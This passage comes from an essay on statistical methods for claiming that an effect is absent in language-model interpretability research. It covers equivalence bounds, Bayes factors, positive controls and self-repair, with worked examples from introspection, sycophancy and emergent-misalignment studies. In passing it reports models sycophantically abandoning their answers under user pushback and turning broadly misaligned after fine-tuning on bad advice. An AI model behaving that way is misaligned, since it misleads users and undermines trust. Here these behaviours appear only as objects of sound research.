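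This verdict is common when measurements are precise. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared five ways of routing tokens in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. They set a bound of 0.03 on the difference in loss (the model's average prediction error). All ten pairs of designs passed the equivalence test, yet six also showed a detectable difference. A sixth design, with a standard router, had a loss 0.033 below the best of the five, and they use it to show that their measurement can detect a difference larger than the bound. The largest gap among the five was 0.023, so with a bound of 0.02 they would not all have been equivalent, and with a bound of 0.04 the standard router might have counted as equivalent too.

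### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

To work out the sample size, suppose that the true effect is zero. The test passes if the average falls within δ − 1.645 SE of zero on either side. For 80% power, the chance of falling outside that range can be 10% in each direction, which puts its edges 1.28 standard errors from zero. So δ has to be at least 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors. When each prompt gives one difference between the two conditions, and these differences have standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√n, and the number of prompts is

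n ≈ 8.6 σ² / δ²

This gives 54 prompts for a bound of 0.4σ and about 214 for a bound of 0.2σ. In the running example σ is 12 points, so a bound of 2.5 points needs about 200 prompts. An ordinary test needs 7.8σ²/δ² prompts to detect an effect of size δ with the same power, so ruling out an effect takes only about 9% more prompts than detecting one of the same size. Claims of absence need many prompts mainly because the bound is usually smaller than the effect a researcher hopes to find.

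With too few prompts, the test cannot pass at all. The researcher's 90% interval from 40 prompts extends 3.2 points on each side of her average, so the test would have failed at a bound of 2.5 points even if that average had been exactly zero. She could have predicted this in advance from a rough estimate of σ.

The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the component does nothing. If switching it off lowers the probability by 1 point, 200 prompts give only about a 54% chance of passing the equivalence test with a bound of 2.5 points, and reaching 80% power takes about 400 prompts. These counts are for independent prompts, so she has to write more if they come in clusters.

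### Where the bound comes from

Statisticians agree on the calculation but disagree over the bound δ, because a wide enough bound turns any null result into a finding of equivalence. The researcher's data from 40 prompts fail the equivalence test at ±2.5 points (p = 0.40) and narrowly fail at ±5 points (p = 0.06), but pass at ±6 points (p = 0.02). Six points is half a standard deviation, a common default. Using it, she could report that the component has no meaningful effect in the small model, even though the bound is larger than the effect she measured in the large model.

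When a claim compares models, as "the mechanism appears only in larger models" does, the most natural bound is a fraction of the effect in the larger model. With a bound of half that effect, the claim is that any effect in the small model is less than half as large. However, the large model's effect is itself an estimate, which low power may have exaggerated. If its true effect is 3 points and not 5, a bound of 2.5 points is 83% of it. She could use the lower end of the large model's 95% interval instead, about 1.2 points, but half of that is 0.6 points and would take about 3,400 prompts in the small model. Measuring the large model's effect more precisely first would be less work.

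A fraction can also mislead if the two models have different starting probabilities. If the large model gives the correct word a probability of 60% and the small model gives it 6%, a drop of 5 points is modest for the large model but removes most of the small model's probability. The researcher should then set the bound as a share of each model's starting probability, or measure effects in log-probability.

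Lakens recommends basing the bound on the smallest effect of interest, which in interpretability is often the smallest effect that changes what the model does. A drop of 2 points changes the model's top choice only where the two most likely words are nearly tied, and the researcher can count how often that happens. This is the best basis for the bound when the claim matters in practice, such as a claim that a model does not rely on a user's nationality when it gives advice. The researcher must then decide what change in the advice would be acceptable, which is a judgement about consequences that she cannot get from statistics.

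Small effects can also add up. If twenty heads each contribute 2 points, each could pass a bound of 2.5 even though together they account for 40. Before concluding that the model lacks the mechanism, the researcher has to switch off all the suspected components together and test their joint effect against the bound.

Convention is the easiest basis for a bound, and the weakest. *Validation of the Italian version of the In-Person Telephone Interview*, a study of a cognitive screening test, adopts ±0.5 standard deviations as the default when researchers have no hypothesis about the smallest meaningful effect. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* used ±0.6 standard deviations on response times, passed every equivalence test, and treated its four test versions as interchangeable. A researcher can't easily tune a bound in standard deviations to her data. But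 σ measures how much the effect varies across prompts, so a more varied prompt set gives a wider bound in percentage points. Anyone who uses a conventional bound should convert it into the original units and ask whether an effect of that size would matter. In the running example, even ±0.4σ is 4.8 points, nearly the large model's full effect.

Some researchers derive the bound from the sample size. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* uses the power formula to find the smallest bound that its number of trials could confirm at a chosen power. With 20 trials in each of two conditions, 5% error and 80% power, that formula gives about 0.93 standard deviations. A study with less data therefore gets a wider bound, so a larger effect can count as negligible. The calculation helps describe what an experiment can show, but it gives no reason to think that an effect inside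 the bound is unimportant.

### Bounds computed after the experiment

A researcher who has not chosen a bound can still report the tightest one her data would pass. This exclusion bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For the 40 prompts it is 5.2 points, so at the 5% level her data rule out average effects of 5.2 points or more in either direction. But every dataset has an exclusion bound, so having one does not mean that the data passed an equivalence test, or that effects smaller than the bound are negligible.

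In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when researchers who use a language model to score research proposals replace it with a newer version. They registered their hypotheses in advance but calculated the margins for their null results from the data, so they call these margins exclusion bounds, not declarations of equivalence.

One experiment tested whether the old and new versions score proposals differently because they know different things. Both versions received the same factual summaries of 128 proposals. The gap between versions changed by 0.06 standard deviations, with an exclusion bound of 0.143. The original gap was about 0.3 in the two model families tested, so the data show that shared facts don't close the whole gap, though they could still close nearly half of it.

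Zhang and Yang also found, in an exploratory analysis of two model families, that listing a proposal's known defects reduced the gap by 0.214 standard deviations more than a mismatched list did. They repeated the test on a third family with 33 proposals and got −0.082, with an exclusion bound of ±0.427. They call this result null in the main text, but in the appendix they tell readers to treat it as inconclusive because ±0.427 is wider than any defensible smallest effect of interest. Inconclusive is the correct reading, since a bound twice the size of the original effect cannot show that the effect failed to replicate.

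### A confirmed null and an undecided one

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, fixed a bound before running the test. They audited SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to abandon its answer when a user objects. SycEval's objections include an instruction to reply concisely. They moved that instruction into the original question and measured how often the model then abandoned its answer.

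With free-form questions, this lowered the rate for Llama-3.1-8B by 5.1 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B the rate rose by 0.7 points on 196 questions, and the result passed an equivalence test at ±4.5 points with p = 0.0415. The p-value is close to 0.05 because the 90% interval only just fits within that bound. Assuming an ordinary t-test, the published figures imply an interval from about −2.9 to 4.3 points, so the result would have failed at ±4. Gupta and colleagues write that the test "confirms no effect", which is too strong. The test shows that the average effect on Qwen3-4B is probably smaller than 4.5 points in either direction, and that bound is only slightly below the whole effect on Llama. This is still a real finding, because the interval excludes a drop as large as Llama's.

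The result for Qwen3-4B was different in the multiple-choice version of the experiment. Moving and slightly rewording the instruction lowered the rate by 7.8 points on 36 questions, which was not significant. Gupta and colleagues assessed this drop against a bound of ±15.2 and reported the result as unresolved. The bound has the same weakness as the one in the neuron study, because it widens as the number of questions falls, but their conclusion is correct. When they reran the experiment without compressing the model's weights, the drop was 11.1 points and just significant (p = 0.0455). If they had taken the earlier non-significant result as evidence of no effect, their rerun would have contradicted that conclusion.

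### When the verdict depends on what counts as an observation

An equivalence test with a bound fixed in advance can still give the wrong answer if the researcher treats dependent observations as independent. Nadaf (2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*) studied why training a model further on narrow bad advice makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Nadaf fixed a bound of ±0.4σ before running the experiments and required the 95% interval to lie inside it, which is stricter than using the usual 90% interval.

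One test for a selective effect did not detect one. Its interval on 195 test items ran from −0.334σ to 0.139σ, inside the bound. But many items were variants of the same question, so they formed only 75 prompt clusters. If the standard error grows by the square root of the ratio of items to clusters, the interval widens to roughly −0.48σ to 0.28σ, which extends past the bound. The 90% interval usually used for an equivalence test would also extend slightly past it, to about −0.42σ. Nadaf therefore withdraws the bounded claim at the cluster level and keeps only the statement that the test did not detect an effect.

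Nadaf also used a bound based on a known effect to test whether mixing bad advice from four subject areas into one training run had more effect than combining models trained on each area separately. The bound was 47.3 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability), which is 40% of the effect of training on a single area. The measured interaction was 12.6 nats, well inside the bound, but the interval was too wide to fit because Nadaf had trained several of the comparison models only once. More prompts would not have fixed this, since they don't show how much the result varies between training runs.

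### Non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test is half of an equivalence test, in which the researcher sets a bound in one direction only and tests whether the effect is worse than that. It needs fewer prompts, about 6.2σ²/δ² for 80% power. When δ = 0.2σ, that is 155 prompts, compared with 214 for the full equivalence test.

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) used an equivalence test to study objects that small language models failed to name even though they picked out the correct description. It tested whether a model's internal states after two wordings of the description were as consistent as for similar objects the model could name, allowing a shortfall of up to 0.30 standard deviations. A separate test looked for a deficit of any size, so all four combinations of results were possible. Phi-3-mini passed the equivalence test with 34 matched pairs (p = 0.012). SmolLM2-1.7B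 failed it with 30 pairs and had a significant deficit, although that finding did not hold up in further checks. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of about one unit, 30 to 34 pairs give only about a 50% chance of passing when there is no deficit, so a failure alone would be weak evidence of a deficit.

A one-sided test can support a claim of absence only if effects in the other direction do not matter, and for a mechanism they often do. A component that suppresses the correct word is still a mechanism, but switching it off raises the word's probability, which the one-sided test would count as a pass. The test suits claims such as "removing this head does not harm performance", which an improvement would not contradict. A one-sided test also would not have helped with the 40 prompts, because her average lies nearer the upper bound, and she failed the test against that bound.

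### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. The factor for the null, BF₀₁, is the probability of the data if the effect is exactly zero divided by their probability if it is not. A value of 10 means the data are ten times as probable with no effect as with one. Unlike the p-value from an ordinary test, BF₀₁ can distinguish evidence for the null from a lack of evidence. It also measures the strength of that evidence, whereas an equivalence test only passes or fails. A common convention treats values between ⅓ and 3 as inconclusive.

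To calculate the probability of the data "if the effect is not zero", the researcher has to say which effects she expects. Suppose that she describes them with a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If z is her average divided by its standard error, the Bayes factor is

BF₀₁ = √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp(−½ z² × τ²/(τ² + SE²))

With her 40 prompts and τ = 5 points, BF₀₁ is 1.7, which is inconclusive. With the same data and τ = 50 points, it is 15, which looks like strong evidence for no effect. The larger τ means she is comparing zero mainly with enormous effects, and zero explains a 2-point average much better than they do. The choice of τ is therefore open to the same dispute as the choice of δ, and it is harder for a reader to see. Papers that report a Bayes factor should state the range of effects they assumed and show the result for a few other ranges.

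Gupta and colleagues report both Bayes factors and equivalence tests. For Qwen3-4B on free-form questions, BF₀₁ was 11.89, in line with the equivalence test. They also tested whether naming a target answer in the user's objection changed Llama's behaviour when the objection already named one. For the strongest type of objection, the effect was 4.3 points on 28 questions, and with BF₀₁ at 3.95 they conclude that the evidence favours the null. With so few questions, an average of 4.3 points could not plausibly pass their own ±4.5 bound. The two results are compatible because the Bayes factor measures whether zero explains the data better than a spread of other values, while the equivalence test checks whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. A claim of absence depends on excluding those effects. Few components of a trained network have an effect of exactly zero, so evidence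 favouring zero over a wide spread of alternatives is less informative than a bound.

### Why power computed from the observed effect does not help

Before equivalence tests became standard, drug researchers used what Schuirmann calls the Power Approach. They tested for a difference between two formulations and declared them equivalent if the result was not significant and the estimated power to detect an important difference was at least 80%. According to *Post hoc Power*, a guide by the consultancy BEBAC, the US Food and Drug Administration was the only regulator to adopt such a rule, which is now of historical interest only.

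The rule can accept equivalence when it should not and reject it when it should accept it. Suppose the bound is again 2.5 points and an experiment with 200 prompts finds an average drop of 1.6 points. The result is not significant and the power to detect 2.5 points is 84%, so the experiment passes the rule, even though its 90% interval extends past the bound to 3.0. The 900-prompt experiment, with an average drop of 1.5 points, has a 90% interval that ends at 2.2, within the bound, but it fails the rule because it is precise enough to make that small drop significant.

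Calculating power from the observed effect is worse, because that figure follows directly from the p-value and so adds no information. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, called using such calculations to interpret null results "fundamentally flawed" and showed that it leads to a contradiction. Two non-significant results that lie 0.5 and 1.5 standard errors from zero have observed power of about 8% and 32%. If high power made a null result more convincing, the result farther from zero would be the better evidence for no effect.

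Some statisticians think this criticism is applied too broadly. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) argues that it applies to judging a single test by its own observed effect, and Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to the view that calculating power before a study is always desirable and calculating it afterwards is suspect. The University of Texas' *Common Misteaks* accepts that some retrospective calculations can help plan the next study. These arguments don't make a single null result stronger evidence that an effect is absent.

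The minimum detectable effect is more reasonable to report after a null result because it doesn't depend on the observed average. In a commentary on Hoenig and Heisey's "The Abuse of Power", vgherard (2024) defends it as a decent guide to the uncertainty but concludes that the confidence interval is a better one. The two differ in Zhang and Yang's study. When they compared real factual summaries with irrelevant ones, the minimum detectable effect was 0.144 standard deviations, but the exclusion bound was 0.174.

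## Positive controls and a worked claim of absence

An equivalence test does not check whether the experiment works. If a bug in the researcher's code switches off the wrong head, her result could pass the test at almost any bound, even with 40 prompts. A tight interval around zero is therefore consistent with either an absent mechanism or a broken experiment.

To tell these apart she needs a positive control, which means running the same code, prompts and scoring on a case where she knows the effect exists and checking that she finds it. Her large model is a partial control, because she measured a 5-point drop in it with the same code. A small model trained specifically to continue repeated text would be a closer match. The size of the control's effect also matters, since an experiment that detects a 50-point drop may still miss a 5-point one.

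Drug regulators have the same problem when a trial finds that a new drug works as well as an old one. Perhaps both drugs worked, or perhaps neither did and the patients were recovering anyway. A trial has "assay sensitivity" if it could have detected a real difference between treatments. The international guideline E10, published by the US regulator as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), treats this as a central issue for equivalence trials. E10 bases the case for assay sensitivity on historical evidence that similar trials detect the old drug's effect, and on proper conduct of the trial. Investigators can also test it directly by adding a placebo group. If the old drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect a drug that works.

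### When other components compensate

Even working code can produce a false null, because a language model may compensate for the part that the researcher removes, which is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they switched off one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which would be an obvious reason for a model to learn backups.

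*Copy Suppression* (2023) examines the first known example of self-repair, in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Switching off all three changes what the later heads contribute, and some of those heads partly make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair for individual heads in several models, including Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of text. It finds imperfect self-repair for many heads in later layers.

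Suppose the researcher's component adds 5 points to the probability of the correct word, and later heads make up 4 of them when she switches it off. With enough prompts, the average effect she measures will settle near 1 point and pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2.5 points. That would show that the model barely needs this component, but the model could still have the mechanism. To check for this kind of compensation, called self-repair, she can measure the component's direct effect, which is what it adds to the output without passing through later layers. If switching it off has a much smaller effect than that, something else is compensating.

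### Can a model report changes to its own activations?

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports a null result with an equivalence bound, a positive control and a check that there was something to detect. He tested whether open-weight models can tell when someone has altered their internal activations. He altered one part of a model's computation while the model processed a question from one of 12 standard benchmarks, then asked it whether its computation had changed. In most experiments he altered the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, at layer 16.

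A model that always answers "yes" would be scored as detecting every alteration, so Ferrara paired each altered run with a sham run, in which he asked the same questions but altered nothing. He also included runs with a random change to the activations, which he tried to make as disruptive to the model's next-word predictions as the main intervention. An unaltered copy of the model answered the same questions from the visible text alone. If the copy did as well as the altered model, the altered model could have been inferring the answer from the text.

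The main score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the rates of "yes" in altered and sham runs. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, so the models said "yes" about 0.14 percentage points more often when Ferrara had altered them. He reported that the advantage over guessing was below an exclusion bound of 0.15 percentage points of AUROC (p < 0.0001).

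As a positive control, Ferrara trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to report such changes. The training used 400 random directions in the model's activation space, and the test used 100 new ones. The model answered correctly on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Its d′, which measures the gap between the two "yes" rates in standard-deviation units, was 5.15. This is the highest value possible with 100 runs of each kind, because the formula replaces rates of 0% and 100% with 0.5% and 99.5%. By the rule of three, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

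He also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input, to distinguish altered runs from sham runs. On 48 held-out examples, it was right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B. He then retrained the probe on shuffled labels 200 times for each model, and none of these versions did as well. Probes at later layers made no errors, so the alteration remained detectable through the layers where the model forms its answer.

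These two checks answer the simplest objections by showing that the scoring can register a correct report and that the activations contain something to report. But the probe learned what an altered activation looks like from 144 labelled examples, and the trained model had 800, while the untrained models had none. The positive control shows that a model can learn to answer this question, but not that the question would bring out an ability an untrained model already had. The control's intervention also differed from the one under test. In the control, Ferrara replaced the activations at the first three tokens with a random direction, whereas his experiments on strength multiplied the existing activation by a constant.

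### What the 0.15-point bound covers

The preprint's abstract presents the bound as a result about eight models, but all 11,216 pairs come from one checkpoint each of Qwen2.5-7B (7,570 pairs) and Mistral-7B (3,646). For the eight-model comparison, Ferrara used only two items from each benchmark, or 24 questions per model. After he removed answers that the software could not parse, 508 pairs remained across all eight models, and two of the models contributed only 10 and 12. His simulations of the precision of such estimates gave a 95% interval about 1.8 units of d′ wide with 16 items and 1.2 with 32. Even the narrower interval extends 0.6 units each way, and a model with a d′ of 0.6 that gave false alarms on 10% of sham runs would notice about a quarter of the alterations.

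A third experiment extends the null result beyond layer 16. In three models, Ferrara altered attention heads, residual-stream sites and the features of sparse autoencoders (separately trained networks that split activations into more interpretable parts), at depths from layer 8 to layer 31. The AUROC was 0.5036 over 1,113 pairs. The experiment covers a useful range of sites and depths, but it used only four questions from each of four benchmarks.

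Some counts in the preprint fit eight models and others fit nine. Eight models, 12 benchmarks and two versions of the intervention make 192 combinations, but Ferrara reports 216, which fits nine models. Each combination has 16 measurements, so his total of 3,072 fits eight models, but his 864 rows per condition fit nine. The table of models gives the number as nine but lists eight. The higher counts probably include Qwen3-14B, which Ferrara ran and then excluded because it gave a usable answer on only 5 of 384 trials. Adding those 384 trials to 3,072 gives 3,456, the total for 216 combinations.

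This slip doesn't affect the tight bound, but another discrepancy might. The benchmark table lists 32 items from each of 12 benchmarks for the two-model experiment, or 384 distinct questions. An appendix describes six combinations of model and benchmark, which would mean three benchmarks and 96 questions. Either way, each question appears many times among the 11,216 pairs. The models' outputs were deterministic, so rerunning an unaltered model on the same question adds no information. Ferrara's bootstrap resamples by item, which should account for the repetition, but the evidence is much less varied than the number of pairs suggests.

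Ferrara calculated the bound after seeing the data, and he argues that this means he did not choose the margin himself. However, he also never said in advance what size of effect would matter. That does little harm here, because a model that noticed 20% of alterations and never gave a false alarm would have an AUROC of 0.60, 10 points above chance. His data would therefore have passed with almost any bound he might reasonably have fixed beforehand.

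The treatment of unreadable answers matters more. Ferrara dropped any pair in which either answer failed to parse. When he instead counted unreadable answers as reporting no change, d′ fell from 0.0039 to −0.122, because altered models give unreadable answers more often than unaltered ones. The new value corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.48, about two points below chance and far outside the 0.15-point bound. Ferrara replies that this strengthens his conclusion, since the estimate moves away from detection. That is right if the claim is that models do not correctly report the change. But he defines the property he is measuring as the information that a model's output carries about the change, and an unreadable answer carries some of that information.

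### Answers that hardly vary

The bound is so tight largely because each of the two models almost always gave the same answer. Ferrara's p-values imply a standard error of about 0.02 points of AUROC, which means that the answer differed between the altered run and its sham in only about 20 of the 11,216 pairs. In the eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B answered "no change" on all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs that gave a usable answer, while Mistral-7B reported a change on 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. A model that always answers "no" will produce a very tight bound whether or not it has registered the alteration.

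Ferrara also asked each model how confident it was in its answer. Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence was 0.86 on sham runs and 0.62 on altered ones, and confidence alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). This was the largest of eight estimates, but it is nearly four standard errors from chance, so it would survive a correction for picking the largest. The interval is probably too narrow, though, because it treats 190 answers to at most 24 questions as independent. If the effect is real, the yes-or-no answer was an insensitive measure for this model, and Ferrara accordingly limits his null result to that answer.

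His random changes raise a more serious problem. GLM-4-9B reported a change on 4 of 88 sham runs (4.5%), 6.7% of runs with the main intervention, and 38% of runs with a random change. Ferrara treats the random change as a control that the main intervention has to beat, and concludes that models react to disturbance in general, not to the particular part he altered. But a random change to the activations is still a change, so "yes" was the correct answer on those runs, and GLM-4-9B did much better than guessing. For this model, Ferrara matched the random change by a fixed size and not by its effect on the output, so it may have been the stronger disturbance. In that case, the null result for GLM-4-9B may mean only that the main intervention was too weak to detect.

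### Studies that found detection

Ferrara adapted the protocol from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), which reports a positive result in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt (for example, one in capital letters), subtracted its activations on an ordinary prompt, and added the difference, a concept vector, to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. According to Ferrara, there were no false alarms in 100 sham runs.

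Other researchers have found the same in open-weight models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma-3-27B, which detected 242 of them at least 32% of the time. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests whether models that also process images can tell an injected concept from one in the picture. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues injected a concept into the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and removed it before asking about it.

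| Model | Source | "Change" reported after an alteration | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lindsey | about 20%, concept named | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma-3-27B | *Did I See It or Think It?* | 34.7%, concept named | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | *Did I See It or Think It?* | 61% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with explanation | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 39.9% | 0.8% |
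| GLM-4-9B, main intervention | Ferrara | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, random change | Ferrara | 38% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, main intervention | Ferrara | 0% | 0% |

(The figures from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are the probability that the model gives to "yes", not a count of answers.)

The two rows for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are the most instructive. With a plain question, the model seems to lack the ability altogether. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier internal states, the model reported two in five injections. After an injection, its tendency to answer "yes", read at intermediate layers, came close to 100% near layer 60 of 64 and fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Across 24 combinations of question and background document, average accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 84%. No wording worked best for every model, since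 the document that helped this one reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Ferrara's null result comes from a fixed system prompt that told every model to act as a careful introspection assistant.

The kind of alteration matters too. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found almost no effect when they replaced the concept vector with random noise of the same size, and Qwen3-VL-8B reported only 9% of random injections. A model might notice a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation and still miss the cruder changes in Ferrara's experiments. Model size is a less convincing explanation, because Qwen3-VL-8B is within his range of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He also tested Llama-3.1-8B, but with only 56 usable pairs. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), this model picked the correct position after an injection 69% of the time for one set of concepts and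 21% for another, although the sets' names suggest that the researchers had sorted the concepts by how well models did on them.

The positive results also have weaknesses. Researchers usually report the layer and strength that worked best, which overstates the model's performance. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reproduces Lindsey's pattern in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B but not in Qwen2.5-72B. The first two models also reported an injection when researchers had tampered only with the prompt, so they may be detecting that something is odd without identifying its source. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injections shifted the answers to some confusing factual questions by up to 26 points, which suggests that part of the effect is general uncertainty.

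These objections concern whether detecting a change counts as introspection. They don't justify the claim in Ferrara's abstract that his results "show the inability of current open-weight models to introspect", because he defines the ability as reporting the change better than chance, and some open-weight models do. His own rules for interpreting a null result allow only a bound for the tested model, site, strength and question. Under those rules, his data support only the claim that when he altered layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and asked whether anything had changed, the models' readable yes-or-no answers separated altered from unaltered runs by less than 0.15 points of AUROC.

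### A representation that is missing or only unreadable

Ferrara's probe showed that the information was present in the activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) used a probe to study a harder question, whether a model that chooses one of two routes also represents the route it rejects. At first he could not tell whether the probe worked. Each prompt described a small network of states with two possible first moves, and Gemma-4-31B picked one. From the activations just before the answer, the probe had to identify the second state on the rejected route among six candidates, and to be right in both of two paired versions of the network.

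Sion had fixed a minimum of 180 pairs in advance, and the sealed test set had 293, so the test was large enough by its own standard. The probe was right on 2.0% of them, compared with about 2.8% expected from guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used only features of the text and the model's choice. But Sion then found that the probe could not identify even states named outright in the prompt, such as the first state on the chosen route. It would have failed whether or not the model represented the rejected route, and more pairs would not have helped.

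Sion then redesigned both the task and the probe. As a positive control, the new probe had to identify the first state on the chosen route at least 80% of the time. It scored 39.9%, so he classed the accompanying null result as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, the probe reached 88.6%, and it also identified how the chosen route continued 75.6% of the time. On the rejected route, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 52.1% (interval 48.0% to 55.7%, p = 0.18). This null result is more informative because the probe could now read comparable facts about the chosen route. It still does not establish absence, since the model may encode the rejected route in a form that this kind of probe cannot read. Sion considered a new test with about 600 independent networks, but it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of 2 points, and he decided not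 to run it.

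## What repeated training runs of the same model show

Supporting a claim that a training recipe lacks a mechanism requires several training runs, which few researchers can afford for large models. Most evidence about variation between runs therefore comes from small models that developers trained many times and released.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compares eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using a single training run per size on each of two versions of the same text collection. Every model received the data in the same order to make the sizes comparable. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on questions begins to correlate with how often the relevant words appear in the training data after about 65,000 training steps. This correlation is largely absent in smaller models.

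One run at each of eight sizes is reasonable evidence for a trend with size. If three of the eight models had developed the correlation for reasons unrelated to size, the chance that they would be the three largest is 1 in 56. The runs are much weaker evidence about any one size, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model might have developed the correlation with another seed. There is also a floor effect, because Biderman and colleagues report that the smaller models rarely answer the questions correctly, and when a model gets nearly everything wrong, its accuracy varies too little to show a correlation.

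### Four suites of repeated runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs with new seeds to the existing run at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size. The paper compares this suite with three earlier ones, including the 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues released.

| Suite | Models | Runs | What differs between runs | Checkpoints saved during training |
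|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT, one size | 25 | Initial weights and data order | 28 each, for five runs only |
| Mistral (unrelated to Mistral-7B) | GPT-2, 124M and 355M | 10 in all | The seed | 600 per run |
| Llama-2-7B-style models | 7B | 10 | Initial weights | 21 per run, not public |
| PolyPythias | Pythia, 14M to 410M | 10 per size | Initial weights and data | 154 per run |

Among these suites, the MultiBERTs are the largest sample of finished models, but for 20 of the 25 runs nobody can check when a mechanism formed. The Llama-style models are the only ones close to a size that people use in practice, but outside researchers cannot examine them. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because larger models required too much compute, and used what they had for more seeds and checkpoints.

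In PolyPythias, a new seed changes the initial weights and the training data sequences. The training code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so the contents of the sequences differ between seeds, as well as their order. The release also includes six extra runs at 160 million parameters, three that change only the data and three that change only the initial weights. These could help a researcher tell whether the data or the initial weights explain why a mechanism appears in some runs and not others. The published analyses use the fifty main runs, where both change.

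### Similar scores, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues measured accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests throughout training. At each model size, the ten runs followed nearly the same course. Accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and improved most over the following steps. It then fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest. Such drops are a known problem in small models. On four of the eight tests, every model did no better than guessing, so agreement between seeds on those tests shows only that they all failed.

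They found the same regularity inside the models. They trained probes to read seven kinds of linguistic information from the activations, such as parts of speech and the names of people and places. The probes' scores rose in nearly the same way at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. They also used a method from Hu and colleagues to fit a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states based on summary statistics of its weights. Nearly all the runs passed through the states in the same order, mostly at similar steps.

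Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were exceptions. Their training loss spiked, their accuracy dropped sharply, and they returned to earlier states. Their weight statistics departed from the usual path long before accuracy fell, but this is of limited use as an early warning because final accuracy could be predicted reliably only from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

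Even without these two, the largest models were less regular than the others. The first change of state came at about step 2,000 in the 160-million-parameter models, with no measurable spread between seeds. In the 410-million-parameter models it came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues do not explain this difference, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that runs become more alike as models grow.

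Their rule for finding outliers is also poorly suited to testing a claim of absence. It flagged a run if its accuracy lay more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten. This catches a single run that goes badly wrong. But if three of the ten runs lack a skill and score equally low, while the other seven score equally high, the three lie only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. The rule flags none of them, so it would miss a mechanism's failure to form in 30% of runs.

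The runs look much less alike when the comparison moves from average accuracy to individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the original run, using Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Between seeds, κ rose to about 0.7 at around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there for the rest of training. If each question has four options that the models choose about equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. On the other 38%, at most one of them can be right. Their accuracies still match because each run correctly answers about the same number of questions that the other gets wrong.

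The early peak of 0.7 is probably misleading. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models begin by choosing the same wrong answers. The later checkpoints are more informative. They also measured how well each checkpoint's answers agree with the final answers of the same run, and this agreement kept rising after step 10,000. The runs were settling on different answers, and another 130,000 steps of training did not increase the agreement between them.

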